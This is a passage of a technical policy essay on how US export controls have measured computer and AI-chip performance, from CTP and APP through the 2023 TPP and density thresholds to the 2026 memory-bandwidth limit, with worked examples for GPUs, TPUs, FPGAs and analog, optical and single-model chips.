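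The Bureau of Industry and Security removed 4A994.g on 6 October 2008 in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based Upon a Systematic Review* (2008), the second round of changes from a general review of the control list. The same rule removed controls on data storage equipment and raised the arithmetic threshold for ordinary computers under 4A994. In June 2010, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based Upon a Systematic Review* (2010) deleted the remaining control on technology for developing graphics accelerators and the definition of the two-dimensional vector rate, which no longer applied to anything. Entry 4A994 still exists but does not use vector rates.

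### How CTP scored a computer

From 1991 to 2006 the United States rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula in *Category 4* of the 2001 list has three steps. The exporter first finds the rate R of each computing element, such as an adder or a multiplier, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point hardware, R is the rate of additions or of multiplications, whichever is higher. If a unit can do both in the same cycle, it counts as two elements. The exporter then adjusts each rate for the word length WL, which is the bit length of the numbers:

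TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

TP is the element's theoretical performance. With 64-bit numbers the factor in brackets is 1, with 32-bit numbers it is 2/3, with 16-bit numbers 1/2 and with 8-bit numbers 5/12. In the last step, the exporter adds up the elements in order of speed. For elements that share a memory, the fastest gets full credit and each of the others gets 75%:

CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + TP₃ + … + TPₙ)

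The percentages are lower for elements that communicate over data channels instead of sharing memory, and they fall further as the number of elements grows.

Halving the bit length reduces the credit for an operation by at most a third, but it often doubles the number of operations a processor can do at once. A unit that can add either two 64-bit numbers or four 32-bit numbers per cycle scores 2 × 1 = 2 with 64-bit numbers and 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 with 32-bit numbers. The exporter had to use the higher figure, so the score rose by a third even though the machine was no better at 64-bit work. By the early 2000s nearly every PC processor had multimedia instructions of this kind, which caused the inflated scores that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) complained about when it dropped the formula.

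### The change to APP

The Departments of Defense and Energy tested computers on government workloads in 2004, and officials concluded that 64-bit floating-point speed was the best single guide to a machine's importance for national security. An advisory committee of officials and industry representatives developed a new formula, adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar states in 2005, and all accepted it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The formula took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006.

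The formula is a weighted sum over all the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is how many trillion floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or longer a processor can do per second, and W is a weight for its architecture. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). If a processor cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers, its R is zero, however fast it is with shorter ones.

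The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. "Vector" here means a row of numbers, not a line segment as in the graphics entry. To qualify as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding 64 or more numbers of at least 64 bits. The multimedia instructions of ordinary PC processors don't meet this definition. Officials based the weights on the share of peak speed that each kind of machine reached in practice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 a rough approximation.

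A computer needed a licence for sensitive destinations if it exceeded 0.75 WT, which is 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second on ordinary processors or 0.83 trillion on vector processors. An AMD Opteron core at 2.6 GHz did two operations per cycle, which gives 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT, so it took 481 cores to pass the threshold. A processor of the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, scored 0.0163 WT, so it took 47 processors to pass the threshold.

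Officials intended this to free common hardware from the controls. They chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese engineers had already built clusters of mass-market processors that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The Bureau expected applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90%, or only six applications in six months. Few computers still exceeded the old limit, so the reform mattered more for which machines it would cover in future than for the paperwork it saved.

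The way processors were connected could affect a computer's score more than the processors themselves. The APP guide gives the example of a cluster of servers, each with four Opteron cores, connected by ordinary Ethernet. The exporter counts only one server, so the cluster scores 0.00624 WT however many servers it has. Cray's XT3 used similar Opterons but connected them with a network Cray designed. The exporter therefore counts all the processors, and 1,024 of them score 1.6 WT, more than twice the threshold.

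The Bureau moved the CTP formula to the chapter on electronics, where a few entries on microprocessors and chip technology still used it.

### The GeForce 8800 under both formulas

Nvidia released the GeForce 8800 seven months after APP took effect. The top model had 128 processors running at 1.35 GHz, and each could do one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. Its peak speed was 128 × 1.35 × 2 = 346 billion operations per second. The card had no circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia first added to its graphics chips in 2008, so its R and APP were both zero.

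Under both formulas, exporters also left out processors that were "limited to" input, output and peripheral functions, such as video display. That description covers a fixed-function graphics chip but not the GeForce 8800, whose processors could run C programs unrelated to images. On a plain reading, then, programmability brought graphics chips into the general measure, and the GeForce 8800 scored zero only because of its bit length. Two years later, the GeForce GTX 280 scored above zero because it could do 64-bit operations, about 78 billion per second, which gives 0.3 × 0.078 = 0.023 WT.

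A programmer could also imitate 64-bit arithmetic on the GeForce 8800 by combining several 32-bit operations, much as TMS34010 programmers did floating-point arithmetic in software. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a rating that did not depend on software, so the chip's rating would probably have stayed at zero. The guide makes one exception to that principle, for the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA is harder to rate because its circuits have no fixed arithmetic speed, but the exporter must still rate it, relying on the manufacturer's experience of what users can get out of it. In the guide's example, tests had shown that an FPGA could do up to 50 operations per cycle.

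CTP would have treated the GeForce 8800 very differently. At 32 bits, each adder and each multiplier is worth 1,350 × 2/3 = 900 MTOPS. The card has 128 of each, or 256 elements with a shared memory:

CTP = 900 + 0.75 × 255 × 900 ≈ 173,000 MTOPS

When officials abandoned CTP, the limit for computers was 190,000 MTOPS, a level meant for supercomputers. One gaming card would have brought a home PC to 91% of that limit. Each processor on the card also had a second multiplier that programs could use only some of the time. If an exporter had counted those multipliers, the score would have been about 259,000 MTOPS, above the limit.

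The GeForce 8800's CTP rating can support two opposite conclusions. For officials in 2006, it would have confirmed that CTP was broken, since a formula that rates a $599 consumer graphics card as a supercomputer cannot separate its target from ordinary goods. In hindsight, the rating reflected a real capability. The card was extremely fast at 32-bit multiply-accumulates, the operations that Raina, Madhavan and Ng used three years later to train neural networks on graphics chips. CTP would therefore have been more accurate for AI than it looked for weapons simulation.

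The GeForce 8800 would have been free to export even if APP had given 32-bit operations full credit instead of none. It would have scored 0.3 × 0.346 = 0.10 WT, about 14% of the threshold. Eight of the cards together would have exceeded the threshold, but only if a specially designed connection had joined them. Officials had changed the threshold as well as the formula, and for ordinary processors the new threshold was much more generous than the old one.

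### Tianhe-1A

In November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A became the fastest computer on the Top500 list. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia Tesla M2050 boards. Each M2050, a graphics processor designed for servers, could do 515 billion 64-bit operations per second. In June of that year, the export threshold for computers was still 0.75 WT, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2010 rule.

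| | At weight 0.3 | At weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One M2050 | 0.15 WT | 0.46 WT |
| All 7,168 boards | 1,107 WT | 3,322 WT |
| All boards compared with 0.75 WT | 1,476 times | 4,430 times |

The weight of 0.3 is almost certainly the right one. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, and even if such a group counts as a vector, the definition requires registers that hold 64 elements. Under either weight, a single board is below the threshold and the complete set is more than a thousand times above it.

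APP measured Tianhe-1A well, giving a very high score to what was then the world's fastest computer for scientific work. The export control failed to stop it because nobody exported the machine to China. Chinese engineers assembled it there from parts that were each below the threshold and connected them with a network they had designed themselves.

The rules also covered some parts. Paragraph 4A003.c applied to electronic assemblies "specially designed or modified" to be combined into a computer above the limit. If the M2050 had met that description, five boards would have been enough to exceed the limit at the lower weight, and two at the higher one. But it was a standard product that connected to ordinary servers through PCI Express, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had listed PCI among the common connections for which exporters did not have to add up the performance of processors.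 Exporters also could not use the licence exception for computers if they knew that the goods would raise a machine above the limit for its destination, but this condition did not affect products that needed no licence.

In 2015 the United States added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to its list of restricted buyers, so suppliers needed licences to export even ordinary processors to them. Officials could close this gap without changing the formula, because the gap did not come from how the formula scored the finished machine.

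### Evasion, decontrol or blindness

Graphics chips may have ended up outside effective control because chip makers designed around the rules, because officials released the chips on purpose, or because the measures missed a use that nobody was thinking about.

Little evidence suggests that chipmakers designed their products to evade the rules. To stay below the limit of 4A003.d, a company would have had to make its chips draw more slowly, and drawing speed was their selling point. The GeForce 8800 scored zero because it lacked 64-bit circuits, but Nvidia had nothing to gain from the lower score. Had the chip done 64-bit arithmetic at its full 32-bit speed, it would still have scored only 0.10 WT. Games did not need 64-bit numbers, and the circuits would have taken up space on the chip. Nvidia then added 64-bit arithmetic in 2008 and greatly expanded it in 2010 to attract scientific customers,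 although each step raised its products' APP.

Industry influenced the rules more directly through company representatives on the committee that wrote the APP formula. They had an interest in a measure that would not restrict mass-market processors. Their role can be seen as lobbying or as technical advice. It changed the legal status of products through an open decision by governments, and no company had to alter or relabel a chip.

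Deliberate decontrol is the best explanation for the end of the vector-rate controls. Officials had already raised the limits several times, citing technical progress and the difficulty of controlling goods that companies sell everywhere, and dropping the entry continued in that direction. The evidence that they dropped it for the same reasons is circumstantial, because the 2003 rule cites only the Wassenaar list. The states may have had another reason, such as that drawing speed no longer mattered to their armed forces. Programmability is a less likely explanation, since no official mentions it and the most important advances came later.

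From 2006 onwards, the explanation has more to do with officials' failure to foresee that 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would become important for national security. Hardly anyone foresaw this in 2006, six years before AlexNet. Officials did know that ordinary processors were fast with short numbers, and they excluded those operations because the capability was so common. They had also considered accelerators. The last example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2006 guide is a "hypothetical future server" with an attached chip that has 64 floating-point engines working in parallel. Each engine does four 64-bit operations per cycle at 1 GHz, and the whole server scores 0.086 WT. This closely resembles the graphics processors that Nvidia was selling to scientists a few years later.

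The rules therefore failed to measure these chips partly because of how officials had decontrolled common goods. They chose a formula that did not count what those goods did best, which was arithmetic on short numbers, and that arithmetic later became valuable. This was obsolescence rather than evasion, caused by a change in what people used the chips for. Programmability made that change possible, because nobody could have trained AlexNet on a GeForce 256. But the change would not have affected the control if the formula had counted 32-bit operations and the threshold had applied to single chips at a suitable level.

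APP remained the measure for computers, and officials kept raising its threshold, for example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Meanwhile, the gap between the score and the chips' value for AI widened. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones. APP counts only the 64-bit speed, which is one sixteenth of the 16-bit speed, and rates the chip at 5.85 WT. The United States did not create list entries for advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them until October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the concern was now China's use of such chips to develop AI models for military advantage. The measure in the new entries counts operations on short numbers, as CTP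 had done until 2006.

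## The current chip measure, tested on programmable, fixed-function and analog designs

Entry 3A090, the main American control on AI chips, counts multiply-accumulates, and a digital chip gets the same score whether or not users can reprogram it. The argument from graphics chips is therefore mostly wrong about digital chips when it assumes that present thresholds depend on the class of chip or on a measure tied to one function. That assumption is closer to the truth for chips that compute with voltages or light, because officials dropped the line that covered them when they simplified the entry in 2023. It also fits a limit on memory speed that officials introduced in January 2026 for chips going to China, because that limit counts only one kind of memory.

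### The 2022 wording

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to cover every kind of circuit that could run a neural network. A chip that exchanged data with other chips fast enough fell under 3A090 if its arithmetic units scored 4,800 or more. The calculation depended on the kind of unit:

- For digital units that execute machine instructions, such as the processors in a GPU, the exporter multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length.
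- For other digital units, such as multipliers with a fixed task, the exporter did the same calculation separately.
- For analog units, and for units whose memory cells hold more than two values, the exporter multiplied trillions of operations per second by 8.

If a chip contained more than one kind of unit, the exporter added the scores. An analog signal such as a voltage has no bit length, so the Bureau in effect treated it as an 8-bit number.

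The Bureau called the units that do not execute instructions "primitive computational units" and defined them as having one or more inputs, one or more outputs and "zero or more modifiable weights". Its examples included multiply-accumulate units, artificial neurons, optical circuits, memristors (resistors that keep the last value they were set to) and spiking units, which communicate in pulses as nerve cells do. Because a unit could have zero modifiable weights, the definition covered even a chip with fixed weights. A chip maker could not have escaped the 2022 control by changing how programmable a chip was.

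Counting the operations was harder. The definition counted 2N − 1 operations each time a primitive unit updated an output from N inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs and fixed weights, this gave 1,999, which matches the 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions the neuron needs. But the definition also counted each modifiable weight as an input. If users could change the weights, N rose to 2,000 and the count to 3,999, although the arithmetic was the same.

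The bit length was also ambiguous. Exporters had to use the bit length of an operation's longest input or output, and many AI chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits. A literal reading of the rule quadrupled the score of such a chip. The Bureau used 8 bits in its example, which gave 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second a score of 4,800.

The 2022 rule also counted "bitwise" operations, which compare or shift the bits of a number. One commenter objected that this could include almost any data processing. For example, a Bitcoin mining chip is a fixed-function design that is useless for AI. But if it computes 0.5 trillion hashes per second and each hash takes roughly 4,000 operations on 32-bit numbers, it scores about 64,000, or 13 times the threshold. The chip would have stayed off the list only because of a separate test of how fast a chip exchanges data.

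### Total processing performance

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced these calculations with a single formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second. The 2 follows the convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so the length of the running sum no longer matters. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

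The formula treats units that execute instructions the same as those that do not. It counts only multiply-accumulates, so the Bitcoin chip now scores zero. The measure is narrower than in 2022, but multiply-accumulates make up most of the work of a neural network.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, shows how the formula treats bit length. Nvidia rates the main version at 989.4 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978.9 trillion with 8-bit numbers:

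- At 16 bits, TPP = 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830.
- At 8 bits, TPP = 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831.

The two scores agree because Nvidia's design lets the H100 do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The formula does not guarantee this. An 8-bit integer multiplier is about a sixth of the size of a 16-bit floating-point one, so a designer who replaced all the 16-bit multipliers on a chip with 8-bit ones could fit in up to six times as many, which would triple the TPP. Google's TPU v4, by contrast, does 275 trillion operations per second at either 16 or 8 bits, so it scores only 2,200 at 8 bits, and its 16-bit score of 4,400 counts because it is higher.

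| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 (2006) | 0.346 | 32 | 11 |
| First TPU (2015) | 92 | 8 | 736 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 16 | 4,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989.4 | 16 | 15,830 |

The GeForce 8800, which scored zero under adjusted peak performance (APP), scores 11 under TPP. It would take 434 of the cards to reach a TPP of 4,800. The score is low because the chip is old and slow. Its second multiplier, which made its score under the 1990s formula hard to settle, does not count towards TPP because it cannot accumulate.

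APP still applies to whole computers. One commenter complained that exporters now had two limits and no guidance on which to use. The Bureau replied that TPP measures a single chip, while APP combines the performance of many. By 2023 the APP limit was 70 weighted teraflops. One H100 scores about 20 and a server with eight of them about 160, so the server exceeds the APP limit as well as the TPP limit. The Bureau created a separate paragraph in the computer entry for computers that exceed both limits.

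### Performance density

A threshold on single chips invites buyers to use several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 can do as much arithmetic as one with 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, those with:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
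- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. These have:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could ship many chips in this second group after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days, without applying for a licence.

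The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. A chip with a quarter of its circuits would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but it would still need a licence because its density would also be 19.4. A chip with a tenth of the circuits would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need a licence, but a buyer would need ten of them, and ten sets of connections, to replace one H100.

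TPU v4 is a real chip that only the density test covers. Its TPP of 4,400 is below the main threshold, but Google puts its area at less than 600 square millimetres, so its density is at least 7.3.

The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon, as they do in most processors made since the mid-2010s. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding a large piece of cheap, older silicon to the package. The first TPU and the GeForce 8800 have only planar transistors, so their counted area is zero and calculating their density would mean dividing by zero. This does not matter for them, since both score below 1,600, but the 2023 text has no rule for a faster planar chip. Officials presumably meant to leave such chips out of the density test, because older processes need much more silicon and power for the same work.

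### Rated speed and real speed

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which the Bureau takes to be the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. An exporter can therefore classify a chip from its datasheet, without running any software. But two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently in practice, for example because one often has to wait for data.

Datasheets can also overstate a chip's speed. Nvidia's headline figures for the H100 are twice those used above because they assume sparsity, a technique in which a developer sets two of every four weights to zero and the chip skips them. With these figures, the H100 would score about 31,660. The Bureau tells exporters to use the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every number. The dense figure may understate what some users get out of the chip, since sparse networks can be useful. But it describes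 work the chip can do for any network, and sellers cannot change it by advertising a new kind of sparsity.

### Whether the list of chip types limits the rule

A note to 3A090 lists the kinds of chips the entry includes: GPUs, TPUs, neural, vision, text, in-memory and adaptive processors, co-processors, field-programmable devices and application-specific chips. It does not list central processing units (CPUs), the general processors in ordinary computers. A similar note to 3A991.p, a weaker control on chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, does list CPUs, and its wording, "includes but is not limited to", leaves room for other types. A lawyer might argue from the difference between the two notes that 3A090 leaves out CPUs.

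This argument is weak because the main text of 3A090 covers integrated circuits with digital processing units, without specifying a type. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats CPUs that can run AI as already controlled and discusses whether the Bureau should continue to control them. The list therefore gives examples and does not limit the rule, so renaming a chip would not take it out of 3A090.

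The measure can still be hard to apply to CPUs. CSET notes that CPU makers seldom report trillions of operations per second, and it asks the Bureau to explain the calculation. Suppose a server CPU has 128 cores, each of which can do 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. Its TPP is 4,194 at 2 GHz, which is below the 4,800 threshold, but 6,291 at 3 GHz. Most CPUs have a guaranteed speed and a higher one that they reach for short periods, sometimes on only a few cores, so whether the chip exceeds the threshold depends on which speed the exporter uses.

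The class of device matters more for machines that contain the chips than for the chips themselves. Entry 4A090 covers computers with a 3A090 chip inside, but the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it only to general-purpose computers. The bureau told commenters that it does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers. Exporters must classify such machines without regard to the chips inside. Officials also did not intend to control routers and switches. The premise is therefore right to the extent that the same chip can be subject to different rules in different kinds of machine.

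### A second limit for chips going to China

Until January 2026, officials generally refused licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now decide case by case on licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM holds a model's weights while the chip works, and its bandwidth is how fast data can move between this memory and the chip. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips.

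TPP does not account for memory speed, as the H200 shows. It has the same arithmetic units as the H100 and therefore practically the same TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second instead of 3,350. Consider a language model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 8 gigabytes. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights once. The H100 can do this 419 times per second and the H200 600 times. Each token needs only about 16 billion operations, so either chip's multipliers could produce about 124,000 tokens per second if the data arrived fast enough.

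When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit and TPP is a better guide. Training is similar, so TPP is a reasonable measure for it, but TPP is less informative about running a finished model for a few users at high speed. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4,000 gigabytes per second.

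This is probably why the Bureau added the second limit, although it gave no reason. The second limit made little difference to the best-known chips at the time. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a score of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Either limit alone would have separated the two chips. The bandwidth limit would matter more for a chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory.

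Exporters can't easily avoid the definition of bandwidth by moving the memory, because they must count all connections to DRAM wherever it is, unless they have already counted them as connections to other chips. But the definition leaves out SRAM, a faster and bulkier type of memory that designers build into the processor itself. Groq's first AI chip keeps a model's weights entirely in SRAM, which it can read at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, and its DRAM bandwidth is zero. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them, but the system can generate text very quickly. Unlike TPP, the bandwidth limit depends on a design choice, and it could become obsolete in much the way the premise describes.

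A single measure could instead cover both arithmetic and data movement. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* proposes one based on information theory. The commenter argues that it would treat SRAM designs like any others, because they differ only in the location, amount and speed of their memory. Such a measure would be more complete, but exporters could no longer calculate it from two or three figures on a datasheet.

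### Independent testing

The January rule also changed who checks the figures. Before each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips do not exceed what the exporter stated. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, run the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. The exporter must also explain any changes to the chip model's specifications since launch.

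A laboratory cannot measure TPP directly because it is a theoretical maximum. Timing a matrix multiplication gives the speed the chip sustains, which is lower, so a slow result is weak evidence that the maximum is low. To confirm the maximum, the laboratory would have to find out how many multipliers are active and how fast they can run, probably with the maker's help. Bandwidth raises the same problem, although tests can more easily get close to the rated figure.

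The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses TPP to measure quantity. For any given chip model, the combined TPP of chips shipped to China may be at most half that of chips already shipped to customers in the United States.

### The chip thresholds in force in December 2026

Officials have changed the rules on destinations several times since 2023, but the main performance figures are the same. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to all countries, but in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it would not enforce that rule. This left some doubt about sales to foreign branches of Chinese companies. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that such sales still needed a licence, as they had since November 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau restored the earlier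 country-based licence requirements on 19 November 2026 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

| Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | The chip falls under 3A090.a |
| TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | The chip falls under 3A090.b, if it is below the limits for 3A090.a |
| TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Officials consider exports to China case by case |
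| Combined TPP above 12,000,000 | A data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence for its advanced chips |

3A090 exempts chips that are not for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Since December 2024, another paragraph of the entry has controlled stacks of high-bandwidth memory as separate products, based on their bandwidth relative to their size.

A chip factory often does not know the TPP of the designs that customers send it, so a rule published in the Federal Register (2025) in January 2025 added a note to 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry a month later. Under these rules, factories must presume that an advanced logic chip, however unusual its design, falls under 3A090.a unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows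 that the chip does not. The November 2026 rule narrowed the kinds of evidence they can use, according to Morrison Foerster. Factories also screen designs for high-bandwidth memory and for more than 50 billion transistors. CSET considers this a poor test for CPUs because few of them have such memory.

### A chip whose circuits users set after sale

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits users can rewire, were already hard to rate under APP. One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for a manual on rating them under 3A090. The Bureau considered writing one, as it had for APP, but decided to simplify the formula instead.

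The simpler formula solves most of the problem because modern FPGAs contain, alongside their general logic, ready-made multipliers, which are easy to count. Intel's Stratix 10 NX has 3,960 blocks that can each do thirty 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle, at up to 600 million cycles per second. This gives 71.3 trillion multiply-accumulates per second and a TPP of about 1,140, which is below every threshold in 3A090.

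Users can also build multipliers out of the general logic. An exporter could count none of these, since they do not exist when the chip is sold, or as many as would fit. The formula uses the theoretical maximum, which suggests counting as many as would fit, but in practice the exporter can use the highest figure that the maker advertises. If the maker advertised only the ready-made multipliers, the chip would get a lower score. Flexibility therefore makes the score of a field-programmable device less certain, but it does not exempt the device, because the entry explicitly lists this type of chip.

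### In-memory and optical chips

An analog in-memory chip multiplies numbers where it stores them. Its memory cells form a grid, and each cell holds a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and the current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents in each column add up in a shared wire. Each cell therefore performs a multiply-accumulate, even though the chip has no conventional multiplier.

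Suppose a grid of 256 × 256 cells takes 100 nanoseconds per step, and converters supply its inputs by turning 8-bit numbers into voltages. The grid does 65,536 multiply-accumulates per step, or 0.655 trillion per second. If the current formula applies, its TPP is 2 × 0.655 × 8 ≈ 10.5, and a chip would need 458 such grids to reach 4,800. Under the literal 2022 count, which treated each modifiable weight as an extra input, the grid would have scored about 21, and 230 grids would have been enough.

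It is unclear whether the current formula applies to analog chips. In 2022 the entry had a separate line for analog units, but since 2023 it has covered chips with "digital processing units". On a strict reading, an analog grid is not a digital processing unit, so the chip's score is zero. There are several arguments against this reading. The Bureau's list still names in-memory processors, although some of these are entirely digital. The formula adds up "all processing units" on a chip, without the word "digital". An exporter could also treat the grid and its converters as one digital unit, because its inputs and outputs are digital. Finally, the Bureau described the 2023 revision as an expansion of the control and gave no sign that it wanted to exempt analog chips.

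The omission looks like a side effect of simplifying the text, but exporters have to follow it as written. An exporter in doubt can ask the Bureau to classify the chip. The presumption for factories does not resolve the question, because it does not apply to the older processes that many analog designs use.

Optical chips raise the same question. In one common design, beams of light carry the inputs, a grid of adjustable elements weakens each beam according to a weight, and detectors add up the light that arrives. A 64 × 64 grid that accepts new inputs a billion times per second does 4.1 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP is about 66, so 74 grids would reach 4,800. The 2022 rule covered optical units by name. The current rule covers them only if "digital" refers to the chip's inputs and outputs rather than its internal computation.

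The operation that the formula counts is easy to find in both designs. The doubt comes from one adjective in the entry, which the Bureau could remove or clarify without changing the measure.

### A chip with one model built in

A designer can also build the weights of one finished model into the wiring of a digital chip. The chip then needs no memory for weights and no general multipliers. To multiply a number by 5, for example, it shifts the bits two places to the left, which multiplies the number by 4, and adds the original number. A weight of zero needs no circuit.

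The better reading of the formula is that such a chip does one multiply-accumulate each time it uses a non-zero weight. The formula refers to the calculation D = A × B + C and does not require that users be able to change B. A maker might argue that the chip only shifts and adds, and so has a TPP of zero. But the same argument would give ordinary chips a TPP of zero, because their multipliers also add up shifted copies of one input. The text gives little guidance on weights of zero, because the Bureau's instruction to use dense figures applies to chips that can process both dense and sparse matrices, and this chip can process only the matrix it was built for.

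Suppose such a chip contains a model with 8 billion non-zero weights and can produce at most 15,000 tokens per second. It does 120 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP is 1,920. If its area is 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.4, and it falls outside 3A090. If its designer were not on the approved list, a factory would still have to presume that the chip is controlled until the designer showed otherwise.

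The chip's TPP is about an eighth of the H200's, which fairly reflects how many tokens each could produce when serving many users. But for a single user, the H200 has to read the model's weights from memory and produces at most 600 tokens per second, so the chip with the built-in model is 25 times as fast. The second limit would not capture this speed advantage either, because the chip's DRAM bandwidth can be zero.

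However, nobody could use the chip to train a model or to run a different one. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the 2023 thresholds mainly to restrict the training of advanced models, and for that purpose the chip's score of 1,920 is too high. Fixing a chip's functions thus makes TPP overstate what the chip can do for training and understate how fast it can answer one user, but it does not give the maker an easy way to bring the score to zero.

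### Systolic, neural and optical computers

Entry 4A004, the older control, covers "systolic array", "neural" and "optical" computers of any speed, and their specially designed components. If officials used "systolic array" as engineers do, every TPU would need a licence for many destinations. That would include Google's Edge TPU, which does 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 32 and went on sale in a USB stick for about $60.

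Officials instead name TPUs in the note to 3A090, which uses speed to determine whether a chip is controlled. TPUs also seem to fall outside the export-control definition of a systolic array computer, which requires control of the data at the level of logic gates. A computer built from FPGAs fits that definition better, since some FPGAs can rewire part of their circuits while running.

The definition requires a neural computer to have hardware that can change the weights and the number of connections between its components based on earlier data. GPUs and TPUs do not fit because they treat weights as ordinary data, which software changes. A chip with a built-in model does not fit either, because it cannot change its weights. The most likely candidates are experimental chips that imitate nerve cells and learn in their own circuits. An in-memory chip might qualify if it adjusts its own cells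 as it learns, but not if it only runs a model trained elsewhere.

To meet the definition of an optical computer, a machine must represent data with light, and its logic elements must consist of directly coupled optical devices. The grid in an optical AI chip may meet this definition, since light passes from one element to the next. But most designs convert the light into electrical signals after each layer of the network, so a maker could argue that the logic is partly electronic.

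The Bureau of Industry and Security kept these three classes in 2023 and added a paragraph for any such computer that also meets the performance limits of 4A090. By mistake, the change removed national-security controls from computers in the new paragraph and left only regional-stability controls, which applied to fewer countries. A fast neural computer could therefore have needed a licence for fewer destinations than a slow one. The Bureau restored the missing controls in April 2024.

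The class names still have legal force, but they cover few of the chips that people use for AI today. They matter most for chips that TPP measures poorly. An optical or self-adjusting analog chip might score zero on TPP because it is not "digital", but it could still be controlled as a component of an optical or neural computer, whatever its speed.

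## Whether AI accelerators are becoming more programmable

AI accelerators are becoming more programmable in some ways and less in others. Google's TPUs became more programmable within two years, as graphics chips had before them. The first TPU, in 2015, could only run trained models, while the second, in 2017, could also train new ones. GPUs were programmable before they became important for AI and still are, but most of the speed Nvidia has added since 2017 comes from circuits that only multiply matrices. Several companies now make chips for running models but not training them, and one of these chips runs only a single model. The argument's second premise, that AI accelerators are making the same change as graphics chips, therefore fits TPUs well but most other accelerators poorly.

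### Signs of programmability

Five features make an AI chip more programmable, and a chip can have some of them without the others:

- an instruction set made of small steps, such as adding two numbers, which programmers can combine in ways the designers did not plan
- control flow, meaning that a program on the chip can loop, or choose its next step according to an earlier result
- a choice of number formats
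- a choice of operations that run at full speed, since a program that runs very slowly is of little use
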